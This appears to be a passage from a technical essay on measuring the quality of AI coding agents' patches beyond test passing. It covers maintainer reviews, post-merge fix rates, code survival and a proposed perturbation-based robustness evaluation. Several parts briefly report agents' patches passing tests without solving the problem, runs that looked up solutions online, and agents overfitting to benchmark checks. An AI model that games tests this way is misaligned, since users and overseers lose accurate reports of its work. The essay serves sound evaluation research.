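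Structural measures can also give conflicting results for the same code. When Chen and colleagues compared successful solutions with the developers' code, 15 of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers' extra lines were an investment in quality. But the developers' changes cover months of work, some of which the tests may not check, so the extra lines could be additional features.

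Code structure may still matter. Nearly all the agents' programs were heavily eroded, which makes it harder to detect a benefit from clean code, and a series of at most eight checkpoints may be too short for the harm from poor structure to appear. The average cost per checkpoint also more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and larger programs with more complex functions tended to cost more to extend. None of these benchmarks measured how structure affects people who edit the code.

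A single score for a whole program may also be too general to predict the effect of a particular edit. In forge, changing how the program treats an option with no value would mean editing the code for all seven options. If a programmer missed one, the program would behave inconsistently. The duplication would do no harm if nobody ever changed how options work, but the program's erosion and verbosity scores would be the same in both cases.

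## What maintainers reject and what happens after merging

Someone who has maintained a program for years might spot the edit that will cause trouble, which an erosion score for the whole program can't do. When reviewing a patch, a maintainer can object to a case that no test covers or to an assumption that the next release will break. Review is therefore one of the few checks that could catch this kind of fault before a later change exposes it.

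### Maintainers approve fewer patches than the tests do

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two were maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Of the agents' patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

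The maintainers worked on GitHub in private copies of the repositories and did not know who had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they were to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write good ones. For each patch, the maintainers either approved it or requested changes and gave the main reason.

Maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written patches, so their decisions are a noisy oracle. METR adjusts for the noise by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approve a model's patches on 34 percent of tasks, its adjusted score is 50 percent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

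These two averages imply that about 58 percent of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 23 percent of all attempts. Maintainers therefore approved just under 40 percent of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68 percent of the human-written patches. After allowing for noise, METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' passing patches, though the averages suggest 40 to 45 percent.

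The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true approval rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them, and that would make the gap look too large.

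The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the large gap there may reflect that person's standards as much as the agents' work.

METR does not claim that agents can't write mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually receives comments and revises. Better instructions might also solve many of the problems. The study covers one benchmark and models released by September 2025, so it can't show whether newer models have closed the gap. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

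### Why they said no

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The first two categories describe faults that are already present but undetected, like those that test-based re-grading finds. Change-dependent faults would mostly fall under code quality, but that category would also include problems like awkward variable names. METR had no separate category for code that is likely to break later.

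The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more approvals than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts failed only on quality where 3.7 Sonnet's had failed the tests. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

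In a smaller study from August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and considered none ready to merge.

| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
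| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The right-hand column covers only four passing patches, so it is little more than anecdotal evidence. Still, most of the objections are about missing work that a person could add fairly quickly. METR estimated that the passing patches needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, on tasks that had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. However, missing tests leave the new feature less protected against later edits.

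### FrontierCode writes the objections down

A maintainer's time is expensive, and two maintainers may disagree. Cognition's FrontierCode asks maintainers to turn their judgement into written criteria that a program can apply to any patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Lu and colleagues, the grader combines several kinds of check:

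- Hidden tests check the requested behaviour. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the application code, so that a valid patch does not fail over a different function name or error message.
- The project's build and formatting tools must run without errors.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original problem.
- Scope checks limit the size and location of the edits.
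- A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criteria for quality.

A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainer has labelled a blocker. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Running the agent's tests on the old code is a quick and useful check, because tests for a fix should fail there. Most of the tests in the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied would have passed. But a test that fails on the old code doesn't show that the new code is right. In the web shop, a test that expects three pages for 25 items fails on the old code and passes on the faulty `+ 1` patch.

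Adapting the tests addresses the false rejections that affect SWE-bench, but the language model may change what a test checks. Lu and colleagues report an 81 percent improvement in accuracy, but they describe it in one place as fewer false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer false acceptances and false rejections than other leading benchmarks.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the hardest 50. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Claude Fable 5 then reached 29.3 percent. The merge rate, meaning the share of patches that a maintainer would accept, is at least as high as the score, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

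Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Version 1.1 gives a zero to any run that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0. The June scores therefore come from an older version of the benchmark and older models.

Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and has commercial ties to companies whose models it ranks. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cognition's use of Claude Fable 5, Silas Alberti of Cognition praises the model and cites the model's FrontierCode result. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but outsiders can't check the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

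### Foresight or taste?

Another benchmark, Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, reports results with and without its criteria for good design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these figures:

| Model | Basic solve rate | "Tasteful" solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
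| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four models on the basic measure and last on the other. The choice of design criteria can therefore change which model looks best, so it matters whether those criteria predict anything besides a reviewer's approval.

Some criteria clearly concern future changes, such as the blocker in FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` task, which protects against a specific edit that somebody might make to the helper. A limit on line length doesn't protect against any particular edit, and criteria such as avoiding duplicate code fall somewhere in between.

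Taste seems to play a considerable part in what maintainers reject. In METR's study, maintainers requested changes to about a third of the human-written patches, yet rated the average human patch as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. Most of the requested changes were probably finishing touches, although a project's standards can also rise over the years.

Conventions might still help indirectly, by making code easier for the next person to understand. The follow-on-edit experiments found little sign that tidier code helps agents succeed, and they don't show whether it helps people. Neither METR nor Cognition reports whether the patches that reviewers reject break more often under later changes than the ones they approve.

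Some evidence suggests that reviewers' decisions track how code behaves today. Qi and colleagues used an agent to re-run a pilot sample of agent-written performance fixes that projects had rejected. Only a quarter delivered the claimed improvement, compared with 18 of the 30 merged fixes. However, most of the failures among the rejected fixes appeared on workloads that the re-running agent had constructed, so the two groups were not tested in quite the same way.

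A verdict that a patch is mergeable is good evidence that it works now and fits the project. It is evidence of robustness to later changes only if the reviewer considered a particular future change or the written criterion covered one.

### Most reviews are less careful than METR's

METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers judged the reviews good. Ordinary pull requests get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organizations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

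By June 2026, human reviewers were also writing 64 percent fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests than they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 54 percent fewer on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

So even if a careful maintainer can foresee trouble, many agent-written changes enter a project without one reading them. The next place to look for defects is in what happens to those changes after merging.

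### Reverts stay flat while fixes increase

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer doubled and the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. The share fell even though the number of reverts rose, because the number of pull requests rose faster. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised pull requests per developer 1.8-fold and reverts per developer 1.4-fold.

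Bug fixes grew the most, by a factor of 2.6. Developers may have used AI to work through a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new ones. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-authored change, but they could not see whether the later fix touched the same files.

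Two studies of open-source projects made that connection. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from five agents, and from people working in the same repositories. They looked for a later pull request that:

1. merged within 30 days;
2. carried the label of a bug fix;
3. edited at least one of the same files, not counting files that change all the time, such as changelogs.

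Claude Opus 4.8 then read each pair and judged whether the later change fixed a problem the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked a sample of the fixes it identified and found that 90 percent were genuine.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) instead tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line later changed or deleted, the study classified the purpose of the commit that did so. The last column of the table compares agents with people within the same repositories, with 95 percent intervals.

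| Study and event | Agents | People | Agents relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues: pull request needs a fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% | 1.62 (1.10–2.39) |
| Xia and Miller: bug fix changes the line within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.51 (1.06–2.16) |
| Xia and Miller: revert removes the line | – | – | 1.42 (0.57–3.54) |
| Xia and Miller: line changes for any reason | 24.2% | 34.4% | 1.11 (0.85–1.45) |

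The top row gives a ratio of odds, and the other rows give a ratio of rates. In the bottom row, the raw percentages favour the agents but the ratio does not. Agents' lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change, and projects differ greatly in how often they rewrite code.

Using different methods, both studies found that agents' changes needed roughly one and a half times as many fixes as people's. The absolute difference was small, a little over one percentage point in each study. The result for reverts is too imprecise to be reassuring, since its interval runs from far fewer reverts of agents' code than of people's to more than three times as many.

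Xia and Miller also found that agents' lines changed more often, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. When the share of unreviewed merges was 10 percentage points higher, this relative rate of change was about 6 percent higher. This is weak evidence of a link between review and defects, because the measure counts every later change, not only fixes. Together, the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

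### How long agents' lines survive

Researchers also measure how long code stays in a project before somebody edits or deletes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines changed at a rate about 17 percent lower than human lines in the same repositories. Other studies found no difference, or the reverse.

To investigate why, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the 854,139 lines from the earlier study in 88 ways. They varied choices such as how to follow a line through renamed files and whether to count each line or each pull request once. In nearly every analysis, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, either lasted longer than human code or showed no clear difference.

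Across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's lines changing sooner than human lines when every line was counted as independent evidence. But a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines at once, so those lines are closer to one observation than to hundreds. When the analyses accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, which is no more than chance would produce.

Small technical choices had large effects. Some pull requests include copies of third-party libraries, which a project later replaces as a whole. When those files were counted, the share of human lines that changed rose from 30 to 50 percent. In the earlier study, a search for the keyword "auth", meant to find security-related commits, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commit messages.

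Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They too found no significant difference in how soon lines changed, but their answer on whether agents' code needed more fixes depended on how they classified the commits. This makes Xia and Miller's figure of 1.51 less certain. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who had a model read each pair of changes, got a similar result, which gives the figure some support.

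Survival is a poor measure of latent defects. A line can last because it is correct, because nobody has needed to change that part of the program, or because its fault has not yet caused a failure. The `+ 1` in the web shop would count as surviving code until somebody noticed the empty page.

### What a low revert rate can miss

Dividing a month's reverts by the same month's merges understates the rate of faulty changes if the team's output has grown since it merged them. Suppose 2 percent of a team's changes are faulty, and the team reverts each of these six months after merging it. If the team merges 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in July, it reverts 20 of January's changes in July. Those reverts equal 1 percent of July's merges, which is half the true rate.

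Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. Many faults therefore surface quickly, but a 30-day window can't show how many surface later. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor lasted five months before it crashed anything, and the overflow in Java's binary search lasted about nine years.

Re-grading suggests that about one in ten accepted SWE-bench patches is wrong, whereas fewer than 4 percent of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within a month. The two groups are not directly comparable because reviewers had already rejected some bad pull requests. Still, undiscovered faults in merged code probably explain part of the gap.

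**Attribution.** Even when software fails, the change that a team reverts may not be the faulty one. If CrowdStrike had only withdrawn its July rule, someone reading a log of reverts would have blamed the rule instead of the sensor.

Change-dependent faults are especially hard to trace. If a programmer works around the missing `xrange` in parse_crontab while adding new code, the project's history will contain no revert or bug fix.

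Researchers also have to know who wrote the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, 113 developers had no recorded AI use in their tool logs, but 36 of them had at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored. Rahman and colleagues report that in an audit of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, people had written the substantive code in 6 percent and shared the work in another 22 percent. Misattribution of this kind tends to make agents' and people's code look more alike than it is.

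Teams often correct a fault without undoing the original change, so revert counts miss these repairs. In the shop example, an agent could replace `+ 1` with the proper rounding formula in a new pull request, and the revert count would stay at zero.

Agents appear to fix their own faulty changes routinely. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 70 percent of the pull requests that fixed it, while people opened 27 percent. GitHub Copilot opened 95 percent of the fixes to its own changes. This is partly a point in the agents' favour, because a repair that an agent makes in a few minutes may take up very little of a team's time. But a team that counts only reverts will not know how often these repairs happen or how long its users had to put up with the fault.

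### Incidents are harder to count than fixes

The most serious latent defects cause outages, data leaks or lost money. None of these studies links merged changes to such incidents, and He and colleagues say their quality measures would miss them.

Xia and Miller come closest, using automated scans for security weaknesses. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people did, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe ones. Agents also added software packages with known vulnerabilities slightly more often. However, scanner warnings can be false alarms, and most weaknesses never lead to an attack.

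Tracing an incident to an agent means following the failure back to the faulty lines, then to the commit that added them, and then to whoever wrote that commit. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published analyses detailed enough to cover the technical steps. The last step needs reliable labels for agent-written code, which many projects lack. Calculating an incident rate would also require knowing how many agent-written changes were running without trouble at the time, and how often human-written changes of similar size and importance had failed.

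## Designing an evaluation that includes future changes

An evaluator can test whether a patch is fragile before it causes an outage by listing some plausible future changes, making each one to a copy of the software, and checking whether the patch still works. The studies described so far already contain most of the parts of such an evaluation.

### A procedure

1. Write down what the software must do today and how long the code has to last.
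2. List changes it may face. For each one, record the evidence (the project's history, the specification or expected use), a rough probability, and the loss if the code is not ready.
3. Turn each change into a perturbation, with a written rule for what counts as surviving it.
4. Try every perturbation on the reference patch, on at least two correct patches that other programmers wrote independently, and on a deliberately fragile patch that ought to fail.
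5. Fix the list, the weights and the smallest difference that would matter.
6. Collect patches from agents and from people who received the same request and the same repository.
7. Test whether each patch is correct today.
8. Apply each perturbation to a fresh copy of every patch that is, and record whether it survived, failed or left the evaluator unsure.

People who work on steps 1 to 5 should not have seen any patch that will be graded, but they can still consider what a careless patch might look like. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, has a model search for gaps that could let through errors such as wrong defaults, hard-coded examples, and edits made in only one of several similar places. For each gap, the model must describe a wrong implementation that could get through, without claiming to have seen one.

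A model that writes the list will write a different one each time. When Li and colleagues ran their PROBE system three times, it kept between 973 and 1,042 tests, and the average drop in agents' scores ranged from 6.2 to 7.1 points. This variation is small enough for an average over many tasks, though the list for any one task may vary more.

When a perturbation adds code, the new code should call only functions that existed before the patch or that the request names. Under this rule, it would be fair to add a call to Nushell's `is_in_loop()`, which an agent deleted, and an evaluator could then measure what Deng and colleagues predicted. It would be unfair to add a use of `_number_types` in parse_crontab.

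The rules for deciding whether code survives a later change need the same care. Pan and colleagues had two people from outside the team confirm that every hidden test checked something the instructions required. For 108 of the 300 tasks, the team wrote the tests from the instructions alone, without looking at the developers' patches.

If a correct patch fails in step 4, either the perturbation depends on some incidental detail or the patch is fragile. People will not always agree on which. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. An evaluator should report the unresolved cases as a separate count, since counting them as "survived" or "failed" would hide that disagreement.

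The reference patches from step 4 cannot also serve as the human baseline. The evaluator drops or rewrites any perturbation that these patches fail unfairly, and may repair a patch that turns out to be fragile, so the patches end up passing nearly all the perturbations that remain. The baseline has to come from other programmers, who know as little about the perturbations as the agents do. The evaluator should also record whether those programmers used AI, since otherwise the comparison may be between two kinds of agent-written code.

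### A file import and six perturbations

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks for a function, `import_products(path)`, that reads a supplier's product list from a CSV file. If a product is already in the shop, the function should update it. An agent and a programmer each write a patch, and both patches pass the project's tests, which use a file with three rows.

| Perturbation | Evidence for it | Rule for surviving | Agent | Human |
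|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A supplier with 10,000 products is in talks with the shop | The import finishes within five minutes | Yes | No |
| Encoding | A new supplier will export its files from Excel | The same products arrive | Yes | No |
| Repeated run | The request says to update existing products | A second import of the same file changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Renamed field | Suppliers have renamed a column twice in three years | The import stops with an error and changes no prices | No | Yes |
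| New caller | The shop's order import later gained a nightly job | The function works when nobody is logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-on feature | The owner plans a preview of each import | At least four of five attempts to add it succeed | Yes | Yes |

The human's patch reloads the shop's whole catalogue for every row of the file. With 10,000 rows and 10,000 products, it loads 100 million records. It also fails on the Excel file, because Excel can put an invisible marker at the start. The marker becomes part of the first column's name, so the patch cannot find the `code` column. The agent's patch looks up one product at a time and removes the marker.

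The renamed field exposes a more expensive mistake:

```python
price = row.get("price") or 0    # agent
price = row["price"]             # human
```

If the supplier renames the column to `unit_price`, the human's version stops with an error on the first row. The agent's version sets every price to zero, so customers can order the products for free.

The repeated run tests present correctness rather than a predicted change, because the request already requires updating existing products. A patch that created duplicates would already be wrong, even if the fault had gone undetected. The Excel file would also test present correctness if a current supplier already sent one. Both patches handle the repeated run, which leaves five perturbations for measuring robustness.

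Each perturbation also needs its own kind of oracle. The encoding check is a metamorphic relation, so nobody has to list the right products. Measuring how running time grows across several input sizes would explain the human's failure better than a single time limit does. The follow-on feature has to be built separately from each starting point, and the result depends partly on who builds it.

### A robustness score

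For a patch that is correct today, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if it survives perturbation *i* and 0 if it fails, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that perturbation. The robustness score is the weighted share that it survives:

Robustness = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

An agent's overall robustness score is the average over its patches that are correct today. The evaluator should report it beside the share of patches that are correct, and not multiply the two. An agent that is correct on 90 percent of tasks with a robustness of 0.6 would get the same product, 0.54, as one that is correct on 60 percent with a robustness of 0.9. The first agent needs to write sturdier code, while the second mostly needs to solve more tasks.

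The agent's import patch survives four of the five perturbations and the human's survives three, so with equal weights they score 0.80 and 0.60. But some changes are more likely than others, and some would do more harm. The table therefore weights each change by its probability over the next two years multiplied by the hours of work lost if the code is not ready for it. The figures are invented.

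| Perturbation | Probability | Hours lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Encoding | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| Renamed field | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| New caller | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Follow-on feature | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The agent's patch now survives changes that carry 5 of the 10 units of weight and scores 0.50, while the human's survives changes that carry 7 and scores 0.70, so the ranking has reversed although neither patch has changed.

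Both sets of weights have precedent in the ALMA method. Lassing and colleagues weight each change by its cost and probability, and treat all changes as equally likely if nobody has better information.

Perturbations that both patches survive cannot affect the ranking, so the disagreement is only about the others. The human's patch ranks higher whenever the renamed column weighs more than size and encoding combined, which total 3 units here. With 20 hours at stake, that is true if the chance of a renamed column is above 15 percent. The owner may have a view on that chance even without an opinion about robustness scores.

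The score is also easy to inflate. If the evaluator adds five easy perturbations that both patches survive, the equal-weight scores rise to 0.90 and 0.80. The expected loss, which is the total weight of the failed perturbations, stays at 5 hours for the agent's patch and 3 for the human's. An evaluator should therefore publish the score, the expected loss, and the result for each perturbation, so that readers can apply their own weights.

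### Comparing 200 pairs of patches

Testing one import feature isn't enough to tell whether agents generally write more fragile code than people do. Suppose an evaluator collects one agent's patch and one person's patch for each of 250 tasks. Before any later change, the agent's patch is wrong on 30 tasks and the person's on 25. Both are wrong on 5 of these tasks, so 200 tasks remain on which both are correct. Here, a patch counts as a failure if it breaks under any of its task's perturbations.

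| | Human's patch survives | Human's patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's patch survives** | 124 | 16 |
| **Agent's patch fails** | 34 | 26 |

The agent's patches fail on 60 tasks (30 percent) and the humans' on 42 (21 percent). Only the 50 tasks with different outcomes contribute to the gap. With *b* = 34, *c* = 16 and *n* = 200, the difference is:

(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 18/200 = 9 percentage points

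Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, collect formulas for the uncertainty of such a difference. The simplest, the Wald interval, is:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The square root is about 6.96, so the margin is 6.8 points and the 95 percent interval runs from 2.2 to 15.8 points. This formula is unreliable in small samples. The Bonett-Price version adds 1 to both *b* and *c* and 2 to *n*, and gives an interval of 2.0 to 15.8 points, so the choice of formula makes little difference with 200 pairs. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between 0.5 and 17.5 points, because variation in task difficulty would then add noise to both failure rates.

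McNemar's test asks how surprising the split would be if agents and people were equally likely to produce the patch that fails. Each of the 50 tasks with different outcomes would then be like a coin toss. The exact version adds up the chances of getting 16 or fewer heads, and doubles the total to allow for a lopsided result in either direction:

*p* = 2 × Σ C(50, *k*) / 2⁵⁰, for *k* from 0 to 16

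C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of 50. The result is 0.015, so a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 65 comparisons.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact version because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, it gave a false alarm 2.0 percent of the time on average, against a nominal rate of 5 percent. They prefer the mid-*p* version, whose false-alarm rate never exceeded the nominal rate in their scenarios. Here, it subtracts the probability of exactly 16 heads (0.0044) from the exact *p*-value, giving 0.011. Both versions support the same conclusion in this example.

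Among SWE-Maintain tasks where the inherited code had passed its earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found 53 that agents completed only when starting from their own code and 36 that they completed only when starting from the developers' code. The exact test gives p = 0.09, so the agents' apparent advantage could easily be chance.

A small *p* value does not show that a difference matters. If the evaluator had decided in step 5 that only a gap of 5 points or more would affect the choice between agents and people, the interval from 2 to 16 would not show whether the gap is that large. With this much disagreement between pairs, 200 tasks give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The same chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require nearly 800 tasks. Jarmak recommends doing this calculation before the experiment, and giving no verdict if the experiment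 was too small to detect a difference that matters.

Several mistakes can make the result look firmer than it is:

- Tasks from one project tend to fail together. If a single project supplied 20 of the 34 agent-only failures and 2 of the 16 human-only ones, the remaining projects would be tied at 14 each. This is a realistic worry. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), which applied McNemar's test to mutants, one library produced 64 of the 105 pairs with different outcomes. Reporting each project separately makes this visible, and resampling whole projects gives a more honest interval.
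- The two patches in a pair may come from different starting conditions. Jarmak abandoned one planned comparison because only one side had received an altered copy of the repository.
- An agent may write a sturdy patch on one attempt and a fragile one on the next. Running the perturbations again on the same patch does not measure this variation, so the evaluator has to request new patches. Jarmak suggests at least three runs per system, which roughly triples the cost.

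Excluding the 50 tasks with a wrong patch also removes many of the harder tasks. The 9-point gap therefore applies only to tasks that both the agent and the person could solve, and it could be larger or smaller on the rest.

### What to run, and when

Once written, a perturbation such as the Excel file or the renamed column takes seconds to run. Follow-on features take far more compute, because 200 tasks with two patches each and five attempts per patch require 2,000 agent runs. Most of the human effort goes into writing and checking the perturbations.

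The decision to merge a patch has to be quick, and there is no reference patch to compare with. Suitable checks include repeated runs, inputs at and just above each limit, a few metamorphic relations, and mutants of the changed lines. The checks also need a low rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 patches in 100 are faulty, and a set of checks flags 60 percent of the faulty ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. It flags 6 faulty patches and 9 sound ones, so most of its warnings are wrong. Warnings from such checks should lead to human review, and only a clear breach of a current requirement should block a merge automatically.

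Checks that are too strict also reject correct changes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that ten repair tools ranked a correct patch first in 176 cases without a filter called PATCH-SIM, but in only 127 with it. It recommends reporting how many wrong patches each stage of checking catches, how many correct ones it rejects, how many remain undecided and what resources the stage uses. A team can then drop a stage that uses resources but catches few wrong patches.

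Benchmark creators can justify including follow-on features, repeated runs and human baselines because they design the benchmark once and use it on many agents. They must test all the agents with the same perturbations.

A periodic audit suits code that is already in use. Every three months, a team might pick 50 merged patches at random, apply the perturbations that take more time or compute, and check which of the predicted changes have since happened. An audit comes too late to stop a bad merge, but it includes patches that have never caused a visible failure, which a count of reverts leaves out.

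### When agents train on the perturbations

Once developers train agents to handle a known set of perturbations, the agents' scores will overstate how well they handle changes outside that set. Some of what the agents learn will still be useful. An agent that always removes Excel's invisible marker writes better import code, even if it learned the habit from a benchmark.

Training could also reward speculative generality, which limits on the scope of a patch, like those in FrontierCode, help to counter.

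The usual defence is to publish some perturbations and hide others. If an agent's code survives 90 percent of the public perturbations but only 60 percent of equally difficult hidden ones, the agent has probably overfitted to the public set. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. If the same holds for perturbations, hidden ones will matter most for large changes.

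Hiding the files is not enough if developers can keep requesting results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* classifies a hidden test as visible once its pass or fail results are used to choose a patch. Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even without deliberate fitting. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an agent, each tested on 50 hidden perturbations, and each version's code would survive 60 percent of changes in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 73 percent by luck. A benchmark should therefore limit submissions and replace some hidden perturbations each round. Keeping a few old ones unpublished makes it possible to compare rounds.

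Software can do part of the replacement. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes a generator that rewrites a repository in many ways while keeping the task the same, which makes it harder for an agent to recognize a task from training. The generator does not produce new kinds of future change, so people still have to find those in project histories and plans.

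### Can an evaluator predict the future?

One objection to step 2 is that nobody can predict how software will change, and the poor forecasts for the Dutch customs system support this. A robustness score therefore shows only how well a patch survived the listed changes, and should not be treated as the probability that it will last. Many of those changes can be listed without guessing the next feature, because files get larger, jobs run twice and suppliers rename columns in all sorts of projects, whatever their owners decide to build.

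A comparison also needs less foresight than an absolute forecast. In the import example, the evaluator did not have to know how likely a preview feature was, because both patches could accommodate it. Lassing and colleagues make a similar distinction, and their method for choosing between two designs looks for changes that the designs handle differently. An evaluator of patches can fix the list of changes before reading the patches and then check which changes the patches handle differently, but should not search for such changes after reading the patches.

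An evaluator could also test forecasts by listing likely changes from a project's history up to January 2025 and comparing the list with the commits made since. If only 2 of 20 predicted changes happened, the probabilities in the weights should average about 10 percent. The evaluator could also count the real changes that the list missed. A language model is a poor choice for writing the list in this test because it may have seen the later commits in training.

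If a project has enough history, the evaluator can replace some forecasts with a random sample of actual past changes. A patch that still works after each of the 20 changes in such a sample could nonetheless fail under as many as 14 percent of changes of the same kind, at 95 percent confidence. The sample can't be used to estimate the failure rate for changes unlike any in the project's past.
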